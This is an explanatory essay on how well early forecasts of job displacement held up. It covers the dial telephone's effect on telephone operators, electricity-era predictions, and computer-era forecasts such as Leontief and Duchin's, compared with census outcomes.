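# How reliable are early predictions of who a general-purpose technology will displace?

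## What does a forecast of who will be displaced claim, and how can it be checked?

Technological displacement is the loss of a job, or of work that would otherwise have been available, because a technology does the work instead. Economists, journalists and governments have tried to predict it for electricity, the computer, the industrial robot and the internet, and are now trying to predict it for generative AI. Some of these predictions give only the total number of jobs that will be lost. An incidence forecast names the workers, occupations or groups that a technology will affect, and it can be wrong even when the predicted total is right.

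A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) sets out these three features. One of its cases is the electric motor, which supplied under 5 percent of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 and over 80 percent by 1930. Much of the gain came from redesigned factories, where owners could put each machine wherever the work needed it instead of lining machines up along the belts and shafts of a central steam engine.

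Early forecasts are hard because they depend on further inventions that put the technology to use. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg remark that sewing and polishing hardly looked like natural work for a rotating motor, and that few people would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. An early forecaster therefore has to judge what the technology can do today and guess which uses people will find for it.

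Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of tasks. A bank teller counts out cash, answers questions and corrects mistakes, and a machine may take over one of these tasks and leave the others. An occupation's exposure to a technology is the share of its tasks that the technology could do or speed up. Exposure alone does not show whether jobs will disappear. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects American employment ten years ahead, sorted occupations into four levels of AI exposure in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, but called any effect on employment highly uncertain.

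Many forecasts also use two other properties of jobs, routineness and offshorability. Routine work follows explicit rules, so someone can program a machine to do it, whether it is clerical (filing records) or manual (running a production process). Offshorability is how easily people in another country could do a job's work. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) describes two indices of offshorability. Both rate jobs as hard to move if they need face-to-face contact or presence on site, as child care does.

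### Four claims in one

Somebody who warns that a technology threatens typists could mean any of these:

1. A machine can do what typists do.
2. The number of typists, or their share of the workforce, will fall. This is occupational decline.
3. People who now work as typists will lose their jobs.
4. Those people will end up worse off than they would have been without the technology.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, but teller employment rose. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that many people had expected the machines to put tellers out of work.

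An occupation can shrink sharply while the people who worked in it lose little of their income on average. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used American handbooks to identify occupations whose US employment fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016, including typists, office telephone operators and clothing seamstresses, and matched them to Swedish occupations. It then compared the total earnings until 2013 of Swedes who were 25 to 36 years old and working in these occupations in 1985 with those of similar workers in other occupations. Those who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less, or only about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Workers who started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may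 have reduced the losses, though the same researchers found similarly modest (and noisier) average losses in the United States.

### How an occupation can halve without a layoff

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Take an occupation of 100,000 workers that halves over 20 years. If it shrinks at a steady yearly rate g, then

(1 − g)²⁰ = 0.5, so g = 1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 percent a year. In the first year that means 3,400 fewer jobs.

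Many workers leave their occupation each year even without job cuts. For 2016–26, BLS's *Occupational separations* projected that in an average year 4.7 percent of workers would leave the labour force, through retirement or for other reasons, and 6.4 percent would switch to another occupation. Together that is 11.1 percent, or 11,100 people in the first year of the example. Employers who want 3,400 fewer workers can leave some of those posts unfilled and will still have to hire about 7,700 newcomers. The 4,700 people who leave the labour force would alone cover the cut. According to BLS's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency expects more workers to leave than jobs to disappear in most declining occupations.

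Whether an occupation can shrink without forcing anyone out depends on the speed of the decline. If 11.1 percent leave every year and nobody replaces them, the occupation halves in about six years. If employers can count only on people who leave the labour force, it takes about 14. Any faster decline forces somebody out. The calculation can also fail because the BLS rates are averages that vary widely between occupations, and because they count everyone who leaves, presumably including people whose employer dismissed them. The leavers also have to be in the right places, since a firm that closes displaces its staff even if enough people are leaving the occupation elsewhere.

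A decline without layoffs still harms some people. At these rates, a stable occupation of 100,000 workers would take on about 222,000 newcomers in 20 years, while the shrinking one would take on about 113,000. The loss falls on entrants, the people who would have joined the occupation later, rather than on incumbents, the people already in it when the technology arrives. Entrants are hard to find in any data because nobody records the job that a person did not get.

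American telephone operators had the opposite experience. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced manual switchboards with dial equipment in over half the US network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 2,846 smaller cities, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and never recovered. This was an entry-level job with high turnover, so the change may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the young women in the largest cohorts.

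The employment rate of young women who later looked for work did not fall, although someone making a forecast in 1920 could reasonably have worried most about them. Offices and restaurants hired more of them, though less so in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. Existing operators fared worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. A forecast that operators' jobs would disappear would have been right, but it would have been wrong to infer that young women would go without work, or to assume from their employment rate that existing operators were unharmed.

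Published forecasts and their readers seldom separate claims about what machines could do from claims about which jobs will be lost. In the 2010s the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. They called these jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", as quoted by the European research project Technequality. Taken literally, that is a claim about what machines could do. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), an article from a Washington think tank, treats it as a failed prediction of job loss. Careful economists also read it as a forecast of job loss. Edin and colleagues list the figure among forecasts of "occupational displacement", and Atalay describes it as the probability that automation will cost workers their jobs. This reading is understandable, because even a loose date encourages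 people to check whether the jobs have gone.

### What there is to score

A follow-up study takes an earlier forecast and compares it with what later happened. For an incidence forecast there are four things to compare:

- **Direction:** did the occupation grow or shrink?
- **Ranking:** did the occupations that the forecaster expected to do worst in fact do worse than the others?
- **Size:** how large was the change?
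- **Timing:** when did it come?

A forecast can be right about the direction, size or timing of a change in employment and wrong about the others. In 2010 BLS expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7 percent over the decade, but by Atalay's account it fell by almost half, so even the direction was wrong. For 2014–24, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency got the direction right for 86 percent of occupational groups, but average growth was 12.9 percent, compared with a projected 6.5 percent. The Google cofounder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years, and they were not. For a young driver choosing a career that year, the timing mattered at least as much as the direction.

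Getting the direction of change right is also an easy test to pass when most occupations grow. In the BLS evaluation, 18 of the 22 major occupational groups grew, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right for about 82 percent of them without identifying any of the four that didn't grow.

To score the pattern as a whole, researchers often use explained variation, written R². Picture a chart with one dot per occupation, the forecast on the horizontal axis and actual growth on the vertical one, and draw the straight line that fits the dots best. Then

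R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the dots to the line) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the dots to the average growth rate),

with all distances measured vertically. If the forecast is no help, the line does no better than guessing the average for every occupation, and R² is 0. If every dot sits on the line, R² is 1. Atalay's figure for the projections that BLS made in 2010 is 0.256, which means that they accounted for about a quarter of the differences in growth between occupations.

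Because the fitted line can take any slope and height, R² measures how well a forecast captures the pattern of growth across occupations and is unaffected by errors in overall size. A forecast that put every occupation's growth at half the true rate would have an R² of 1. Atalay could therefore score Frey and Osborne's index, which is a probability rather than a growth rate, on the same scale as the BLS projections.

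A forecast's score also has to be compared with a benchmark. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) had no benchmark for the agency's 1989 projections for the year 2000 because no other organisation had made any. The usual substitute is a naive forecast that extends an occupation's past growth. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* does this for industries, with a straight line through the previous ten years, but for occupations the agency assumes that each one keeps its present share of all jobs. That assumption is easier to beat. If secretaries have been a shrinking share of the workforce for 30 years, a forecaster who expects the decline to continue will beat it without knowing anything about the technology, but would do no better than a forecast that extends the trend.

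### Where scoring goes wrong

Vague forecasts are the most obvious problem. Frey and Osborne's estimate covers "some unspecified number of years", so it has no date by which it must come true. Anyone who scores it has to choose a year and an interpretation, and those choices can change the result.

Occupational categories change too. The US government revised its list of occupations in 2010 and again in 2018. When BLS scored its 2012–22 projections, it kept only the occupations that matched one to one between the old and new lists. The ones it left out may well include some of the jobs that technology had changed the most. For 2014–24 it built a mapping that covered every occupation, but this meant splitting and merging some of them by formula. Edin and colleagues had to match about 1,400 Swedish occupation codes used in 1990 with the 172 codes in the data from 1996 onwards. They counted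 only falls of more than 25 percent as decline, partly because a smaller fall might come from mismatched codes.

Other events during the forecast period also affect employment. BLS attributes its low growth figure for 2014–24 to the recoveries after the 2008 recession and the pandemic, and it did not score its 2010–20 projections at all because COVID-19 had distorted the final year. Recessions are easy to date, but slower forces are harder to separate because they often affect the same jobs. Atalay names computers, trade and the long shift from manufacturing to services, and finds that Frey and Osborne's automation index has a correlation of 0.79 with a simple measure of how routine an occupation is. A decline in a routine occupation therefore supports nearly every forecast that predicted it, whatever the predicted cause. Feigenbaum and Gross could isolate the effect of the dial telephone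 because some cities adopted it years before others, but national forecasts rarely have such a comparison group.

People also act on forecasts. BLS projections guide career counselling, and in the theoretical model that Edin and colleagues use, workers who learn early enough that an occupation will decline may choose a different one from the start. An accurate warning can therefore reduce the number of workers in the occupation when it declines.

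A final problem is that the forecasts available to check may not be a fair sample. Atalay's article opens with the economist Irving Fisher, who declared in October 1929, eight days before the crash, that stock prices had reached a lasting high plateau. People remember Fisher's prediction because it was so wrong, so a collection of well-known old predictions is a poor guide to how forecasters usually do. The BLS projections avoid this problem because the agency publishes a figure for hundreds of occupations before anyone knows the outcome. A more recent BLS article goes some way towards a fair sample of other people's forecasts. It takes the occupations that widely cited works on automation had named as highly vulnerable, and compares their growth over 2008–18 with their growth in the previous decade and with the agency's own projections. But selecting widely cited works still leaves out cautious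 forecasts that nobody quoted.

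## Who was expected to lose work to electricity, and who did?

Few predictions about electricity in its first decades named the workers who would lose their jobs to it. Inventors and manufacturers were selling the technology, and political writers were arguing for a different society. Telephone operators are the exception. In 1917 their largest employer estimated how many of them it could do without, and in 1932 a government bureau counted the jobs already lost. Economists have since traced what happened to the women who did this work.

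### Servants and housewives

In a 1912 interview with *Good Housekeeping*, Thomas Edison came close to naming servants as a group that electricity would displace, though he did not mention what they would do instead. Rutgers' online exhibit *Edison's Speculations on the Future* quotes his prediction that the housewife of the future would be "neither a slave to servants nor herself a drudge". Electricity would make her "a domestic engineer", and much of the energy that women saved would go into "broader, more constructive fields".

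Advertisers were blunter about replacing servants. An old Westinghouse advertisement in Scientific American's *Electric Utilities for the Household* promotes electricity to anyone wondering "how to keep house with less help, or perhaps none at all". Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home* describes an industry handbook that recommended appliances for every room, plus the porch, garage and stable, and says the appliances made great substitutes for servants.

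Electricity did not give housewives the release from housework that Edison promised. According to *Electricity and the Housewife*, an article on the engineering-history website ETHW, washing machines and vacuum cleaners made housework more efficient but also raised the standard of cleanliness, so that cleaning the carpets once a season was no longer enough. Most people in the United States and Europe got these appliances only between about 1930 and 1950.

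The prediction about servants is harder to judge because other employers were competing for the same women. About 20 percent of American women who worked outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950. A census would look the same whether a maid left for an office job and the household then bought a vacuum cleaner, or the household bought the vacuum cleaner and then dismissed her.

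It is also unclear whether these were forecasts at all. *Electrical futures past*, an essay on early electrical futurism, argues that electrical writers borrowed from popular science fiction to create self-fulfilling prophecies. They wanted readers to buy the future they described, so they had good reason to dwell on household comfort and little reason to ask who would lose a job in the home.

### Small workshops and large factories

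The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin predicted that small workshops would benefit from electricity. In the 1912 edition of *Fields, Factories and Workshops*, he used the German censuses of 1882, 1895 and 1907 to argue that small trades were surviving beside the great factories. He wrote in the preface, reproduced on the Anarchy Archives website, that electricity helped them because villages could draw power from a nearby stream, and in some cities the machinery that lit the streets and houses at night could drive workshop tools by day. He expected small workshops to survive wherever taste mattered or patterns kept changing, in trades such as toys, instruments, watches, bicycles and fancy textiles.

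This forecast is more specific than anything in Edison's interview, since it gives a reason why some trades should do better than others. But it is about firms. The number of small watchmaking shops can rise while half the existing watchmakers go out of business, and Kropotkin could not track individual people with his censuses. Electric motors bring cheap power to village workshops, but they also let the owners of large factories rearrange their whole plants, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found much of the gain in that rearrangement.

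The record for workers in the large factories consists mostly of descriptions written after the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1932) reported that new processes in the car industry had created some occupations and made some older ones almost unnecessary, with the biggest changes in machining, bench work, painting and the maintenance of machine tools. Electricity was only one of the causes, and neither Edison nor Kropotkin had made a forecast about these jobs to compare with the finding.

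### The Technocrats and thirty million unemployed

During the Depression the argument turned to the total number of jobs. Howard Scott, a consulting engineer, led a group at Columbia University called the Technocrats, who put three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen to work on an "Energy Survey of North America". Time's *Technocrats* reported that the group had concluded, among other things, that half of the 12 to 14 million people out of work would still have no job if factories went back to their 1929 output. The group also concluded that one hundred men in fewer than a dozen plants could make all the bricks the country needed, and that the average worker would need to work only 660 hours a year, or less than 13 hours a week.

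Brickmakers are the closest thing to a named group in these claims, and they are only an illustration. The main argument for job losses was based on horsepower. Time's *Technocrat* gives the central figure, which is that American industrial equipment had a capacity of one billion horsepower, equal to the work of ten billion men, or five times the population of the earth. This is a poor measure of displacement, because if the machines did the work of five times as many people as existed, most of that work had never been anybody's job.

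The figures were also wrong. John Van Deventer, who edited the trade journal Iron Age, checked them, and Simon Fraser University's *Denouement* lists two of the errors. Scott claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold, but it had risen 23-fold in fifty years. He also claimed that each flour worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, but the true figure was 500.

The movement spread anyway. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* estimates that technocracy clubs had as many as a quarter of a million members in early 1933. The cover of The Technocrats Magazine (1933) offered readers a choice between "thirty million out of work in 1933" and an income of $20,000 a year for every family. Thirty million would have been more than twice the number that Time had reported, and the winter of 1932–33 turned out to be the low point of the Depression. These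 claims leave almost nothing to check about who would lose work, because they put millions of jobs at risk without distinguishing between occupations such as typist and bricklayer.

### Counting lost jobs in 1932

Government statisticians were meanwhile studying occupations one at a time. In 1932 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published an article on the displacement of Morse telegraphers on the railways, and the *Monthly Labor Review* carried others on machines that printed telegraphed news and on automatic devices at level crossings. These articles identified the workers affected but mostly measured a change already under way, though the article on dial telephones also estimated how far the change would eventually go.

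The dial telephone replaced a single task, connecting calls, which an operator at a manual exchange did by plugging a cord into a switchboard. At a small automatic exchange with 100 lines, a caller who wanted number 63 dialed 6, which lifted a metal shaft to the sixth row of contacts, and then 3, which turned it to the third contact in that row. Larger exchanges used the same principle but needed much more elaborate equipment.

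To measure the loss, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked how many operators the Bell companies, AT&T's regional subsidiaries, would have needed in 1930 if each operator had still handled as many calls as in 1921:

operators needed = calls in 1930 ÷ calls per operator in 1921 = 213,400

The companies actually had 143,979, a gap of 69,421 "employment opportunities". The article estimated that full conversion to dial would remove about two-thirds of operators' jobs.

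Those 69,421 jobs may have involved few dismissals, and dial telephones do not seem to account for the whole gap. If complete conversion removes two-thirds of operators, the rise in the share of dial telephones from 2.7 percent in 1921 to 31.9 percent in 1930 should have cut the operators needed per call by about 20 percent. The actual cut was about 33 percent. Part of the difference may have arisen because dial telephones went first to the busiest exchanges, but faster work at manual switchboards probably explains some of it too.

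The same article followed one exchange that switched almost entirely to dial between the 1926 and 1927 counts:

| | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 214 | 244 | 186 | 120 |
| Operators in training | 74 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| Installation and maintenance men | 13 | 13 | 29 | 25 |
| All women employees | 307 | 297 | 213 | 160 |
| All men employees | 102 | 155 | 147 | 113 |

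Local calls rose by 19 percent between 1925 and 1930. At the 1925 rate of work, the exchange would have needed about 344 operators, including trainees, to handle them. It had 124, or 64 percent fewer, which is consistent with the estimate of two-thirds.

As the trainee row shows, the company almost stopped hiring beginners when it made the switch, while it still had half as many experienced operators in 1930 as in 1926. Most of the early loss fell on entrants, and almost all of it fell on women, since the exchange employed more men in 1930 than in 1925.

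A 1937 New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive shows how job totals can hide who lost work. The number of operators fell from 135 to 41 at one telephone exchange and from 92 to 22 at another, while the companies increased the number of mechanics to 52 and 36. The reporter concluded that displacement "was not so heavy as might be expected". That is fair as a count of jobs, but few operators would have got the new jobs if, as in the United States, nearly all the new mechanics were men.

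### Right about the switchboard, wrong about the date

AT&T had made its own estimate much earlier. In 1917 its engineers recommended dial switching for large cities with several exchanges and manual service for smaller cities with only one. Records from that decade, which Feigenbaum and Gross found in the AT&T archives, include a projection that dial equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

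This is about as good as a forecast of who will lose work gets. It specified an occupation, a kind of city and a size of loss. The predicted loss was close to the actual fall of 50 to 80 percent among young operators, and the losses came mostly in the places that AT&T's engineers had picked. By 1940, 86 of the 100 largest American cities had at least one dial exchange, and population explained more about whether and when a city switched than any other characteristic did.

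But it was a poor guide for any particular operator. Each regional company decided when to convert, and preparing an exchange took two or three years. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Worcester, a somewhat larger manufacturing city, switched in June 1930, and Lowell, ten miles from Lawrence, in March 1939. Women of the same age doing the same work in Lawrence and Lowell, both mill towns, could therefore lose their jobs more than fourteen years apart.

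People who extended the forecast to the whole country got the timing wrong by decades. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) quotes a fear raised at a 1940 congressional hearing that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". AT&T replaced the last local operators in its network with dial telephones in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

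AT&T was slow to replace telephone operators with mechanical switching. Call switching affected nearly everything else the company did, from equipment to billing and prices, so AT&T first had to adapt the business and the machines to each other. Even then, the savings were large only in big markets, because an operator's work grows more complicated as the number of possible connections grows, and operators in small towns could manage it easily. The Depression and wartime limits on copper caused further delays.

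Meanwhile the occupation as a whole was growing. The census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of Bell telephones already had dials. The number fell to 153,000 in 1940 but then rose again. ETHW's *Telephone Operators* puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, over twice as many as the Bell companies employed in 1930. The sources may count operators differently, but hardly by enough to account for the rise. People were making many more long-distance calls, which still needed an operator. In the exchange that the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed, toll calls increased by 54 percent in five years.

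The forecast decline happened in each city that switched but did not happen nationally until about 1950, so a national follow-up study in 1930 would have shown the forecast to be wrong.

### What happened to the women at the switchboards

Individual operators are hard to follow from one census to the next because the records identify people by name, and most women changed theirs when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census entries to their own ancestors, to trace 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with working women of similar age, race and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

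Ten years after the starting census, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators than they would otherwise have been, which cut the rate at which women stayed in the job by roughly one-third. The drop was 12 to 14 points for those aged 26 or over. Few of them found another job in the telephone industry or moved to a hotel or private firm's switchboard.

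Age made the largest difference to what happened to operators next. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the displacement in that age group. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among those who kept working, the switch lowered the typical pay of their later occupations by about 5 percent and made them about 10 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paid occupation.

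These averages are modest partly because many women would have left anyway. Operator turnover reached 40 percent a year, and only 41 percent of all the women in the comparison were working a decade later. Most of the harm fell on the minority who had treated switchboard work as a career.

In 1933 Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau reported on 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in retail and eight in offices. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards. *Unemployment in the United States* argues for a job-placement service run with the advice of employers and unions, and groups older workers with those displaced by technology as people who needed special help. Its complaint that many industries refused to hire anyone past a certain age fits the operators'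 experience well.

### The women who would have followed them

People more often worried about the next generation, and that worry was mostly wrong. In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross describe a fear in the 1920s and 1930s that the lost opportunities for young women would never come back. Their city-by-city comparison shows that young women mostly found other work.

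Among young white American-born women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a switch. The share working in restaurants rose by 0.8 points, as typists, stenographers and secretaries by 0.5, and in beauty parlours by 0.1. Together, these gains offset almost all of the loss. If the women had spread across these occupations in proportion to their existing size, secretarial work would have gained less than 0.2 points and restaurants less than 0.1.

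Employment held up better than job quality. Women in their early twenties often moved into secretarial work, which paid about as well as switchboard work. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

The finding that employment did not fall is also less precise than it sounds. The estimated change is close to zero, but the data rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10 percent significance level, a weaker standard than economists usually want. They cannot rule out a 10 percent rise or fall in wages. The evidence favours the paper's inference that demand for these women grew, but does not settle it.

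The dial telephone itself did not create the new demand for secretaries. AT&T usually raised its rates when it converted a city to dial, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Most of the new secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had never employed a secretary before. Doctors, for instance, began to hire stenographers to take notes on patients. Studying the switchboard would not have shown a forecaster in 1920 that doctors would want stenographers.

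These were also the better opportunities of the period, and only some women could get them. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the women who lost switchboard work were nearly all white, and employers in other fields may have been more willing to hire them than other women. Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether these women pushed other groups out of secretarial and restaurant work and found no sign of it.

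### How far one occupation can stand in for the rest

Telephone operators are an unusually clear case of displacement, because one task made up most of the job, one company employed most of the operators, and local newspapers printed the date a machine took over. Factory electrification changed many jobs at once and seldom eliminated one on a known date. Early forecasts are therefore least informative about the largest industrial use of electricity.

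Systematic forecasts are missing too. Edison, Kropotkin and the Technocrats never ranked occupations or gave them growth rates, so nobody can calculate an R² for their predictions or compare them with a naive forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was not yet publishing regular projections. We can use one well-documented occupation to check whether AT&T's engineers correctly judged the effect of their own machine, but not to estimate how often a forecaster in 1910 would have picked the right occupations out of the whole economy.

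AT&T's estimate also came late. Automatic switching dates from 1889, and by 1917 AT&T had been experimenting with it for 15 years. Its engineers knew what the equipment could do, what it cost and which exchanges needed it. Independent telephone companies, many of them rural, had adopted it before AT&T, according to a Richmond Fed history of the operators, and the first commercial automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Someone who saw it that year and warned young women against becoming operators would have picked the right occupation, 27 years before the first AT&T exchange switched to dial.

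## Did forecasters of the 1950s to 1980s foresee whose jobs computers would take?

Forecasters partly foresaw whose jobs computers would take. They picked out typists and other office workers with repetitive jobs, and most typists' jobs did disappear, but the earliest warnings came about twenty years too soon. Two of the best-known forecasts also expected managers to lose ground, but the number of managers grew. AT&T's engineers had needed to judge only one machine and one occupation. A computer could handle payrolls, stock records, insurance claims and letters, so forecasters had to guess how every kind of office would use it. The first of them wrote while large companies were still installing their first computers.

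### Middle managers

In 1958 the management professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980s" in the Harvard Business Review. Against the trend of the time, they predicted that computers and mathematical methods of decision-making would reduce the number of middle managers by the late 1980s. Top managers would take over more of the planning, and many of the remaining middle-management jobs would become more tightly structured and lose status.

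The forecast that computers would shrink middle management looked wrong for about 25 years. The management writer Peter Drucker observed in *Slimming Management's Midriff* that in many companies middle management had grown three or four times faster than sales. But according to *Middle Management Downsizing*, nearly all Fortune 1000 firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and some observers attributed this to information technology, although earlier research had found that it increased the number of middle managers. One explanation for the conflicting findings is that the effect depends on how far an organisation centralises its decisions.

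Census data give the prediction little support. Managers, officials and business owners outside farming made up 14.2 percent of American workers in 2000, up from 6.5 percent in 1910. The data do not separate middle managers from the rest, so middle management could have shrunk even as the whole group grew.

Managers' share did fall between 1950 and 1970, but the cause was the disappearance of small owner-run businesses. The number of self-employed managers and proprietors fell by 22 percent in the 1950s and 49 percent in the 1960s, as larger companies with salaried managers replaced their businesses. Someone checking the forecast in 1970 might have mistakenly attributed the decline to computers.

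### What people would still do better than machines

In 1960 the editors of a book asked Herbert Simon, a social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, whether machines would manage the corporation of the future, which he took to mean 1985. He answered with the economic idea of comparative advantage, in which each party does the work it is relatively best at. Even if machines were better than people at everything, people could still do the work where the machines' advantage was smallest.

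Simon, quoted in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), wrote that machines had already replaced human muscle and taken over many "relatively simple and repetitive eye-brain-hand sequences". He thought people kept their greatest advantage in general problem-solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in using their legs to take these abilities wherever the work was, over rough or smooth ground. He was confident that a larger share of the workforce would do face-to-face service work, but much less sure which occupations that meant.

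Langlois judges that these predictions held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about progress in artificial intelligence. Census data broadly support this judgment. Service workers outside private households rose from 3.5 percent of workers in 1910 to 13 percent in 2000. Operatives, who include machine operators, assemblers and drivers, fell from 20.1 percent in 1950 to 10.4 percent in 2000.

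But the abilities on Simon's list are so broad that they would have helped few people choose an occupation. Surgeons and dishwashers both make flexible use of their senses and hands. Much filing and typing is simple and repetitive, yet clerical workers were still a growing share of the workforce in 1980, five years before Simon's date.

### Clerks and the first computers

The sociologist Ida Hoos studied clerks directly and reported in 1960 that San Francisco-area offices that had brought in computers lost many more clerical jobs than they gained. *Technological change and employment* (1987) traces such warnings to the mid-1950s, when some experts predicted that computers would displace large numbers of clerks and reduce job opportunities for millions of people.

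Riche (1982), in *Impact of new electronic technology*, reports that clerical employment in the United States grew instead, from about 10 million workers in 1960 (15 percent of all workers) to more than 18 million in 1980 (19 percent). Riche explains that the ordinary volume of clerical work grew by more than computers eliminated, and that managers began to order reports and analyses that had previously cost too much to prepare.

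Hoos may still have been right about the offices in the study. An office that moved its existing paperwork to a computer needed fewer clerks to handle it, while additional paperwork could appear years later or in other firms. The dial telephone had likewise eliminated operators at individual exchanges while their number grew nationally.

Computers also created clerical jobs and then removed some of them. Riche lists keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards, among the new occupations of the computer age. In banking, keypunch operators' share of all staff fell by 29 percent between 1970 and 1978.

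In 1966 the US government's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress responded to fears about automation by arguing that overall demand for goods and services decides how many people are out of work, while technology helps to decide which people and places suffer. It described the labour market as a queue from which employers hire the most attractive workers first, so those at the back, often people with little education, go without work whether or not a machine took over their last job.

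This forecast is about people rather than occupations, as is one that a National Research Council panel on technology and women's employment made in 1986. The panel expected clerical work to keep growing, but more slowly, and thought that minority women, older women and women with little education would find changing jobs especially hard. It also warned that newcomers might struggle to find entry-level jobs. Counts of workers by occupation cannot test either forecast, because the number of clerks can stay the same while the people doing the work change.

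### How Leontief and Duchin made their forecast

The most detailed forecast of the period came from Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel Prize for the method it used, and the economist Faye Duchin. Leontief and Duchin issued it as a report in 1984 and as a book in 1986. The method, input-output analysis, follows the purchases that industries make from one another:

1. Start with a table, A, of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce one unit of output. A car maker, for example, buys steel, glass and insurance.
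2. Take a forecast of final demand, y, which is what households, governments and investors will buy. Total output, x, has to cover this and everything that industries use up themselves, so x = Ax + y. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.
3. Take a second table, L, of how many workers in each occupation an industry needs per unit of output. Employment in every occupation is then Lx.
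4. Change the numbers in A and L to reflect the spread of computers, robots, computer-controlled machine tools, electronic office equipment and electronic teaching devices. Further tables cover the machines that industries buy as they expand and replace old equipment.

Almost all the differences between occupations come from the fourth step, where Leontief and Duchin relied mainly on their own judgement. The economists Hunt and Hunt (1986) reviewed these judgements one by one in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, using typists as their main example.

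Leontief and Duchin assumed that 70 percent of typists would have a word processor by 1990 and that it would save 80 percent of the time spent typing. Together these mean that a given amount of typing would need 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent fewer typists. For secretaries they assumed that 24 percent typed full time and the rest spent a fifth of their time on it. The average secretary therefore typed for

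0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.39

of the working day, and a given amount of office work would need 0.39 × 0.56 = 22 percent fewer secretaries.

The 80 percent figure came from a trade magazine. Leontief and Duchin also cited research that put the saving at up to 50 percent in a Wall Street law firm and 20 percent in a research organisation. A saving of 20 percent would reduce the number of secretaries by about 5 percent instead of 22 percent. They also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work. Hunt and Hunt thought this assumption untenable, because easy corrections encourage people to ask for another draft.

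### The forecast beside the census of 2000

Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition, but they expected the mix of jobs to change a great deal. They projected that in 2000 clerical workers would make up 11.4 percent of the workforce, managers 7.2 percent and professionals nearly 20 percent. The first two columns below derive from Leontief and Duchin's figures for 1982 and 1995, which Hunt and Hunt give in full. The last column comes from the census, with jobs classified by the Census Bureau's 1950 list of occupations.

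| Share of all workers (percent) | 1982 | Projected for 1995 | Census, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 15.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Managers | 10.5 | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| Sales | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Clerical | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Craft workers | 14.3 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| Operatives | 16.6 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| Service | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.0 (excluding private households) |
| Labourers | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
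| Farm workers | 3.0 | 3.3 | under 1.5 |

The worst errors, in the bottom half of the table, arise because the model allowed no technical progress except through computers. Demand for food grew while tractors and seeds did not improve, so the projected number of farm workers rose by 46 percent in 13 years. Hunt and Hunt remark that nobody really predicted this. The assumption isolates the effect of computers, but it makes the projections for farm, factory and building workers useless as forecasts.

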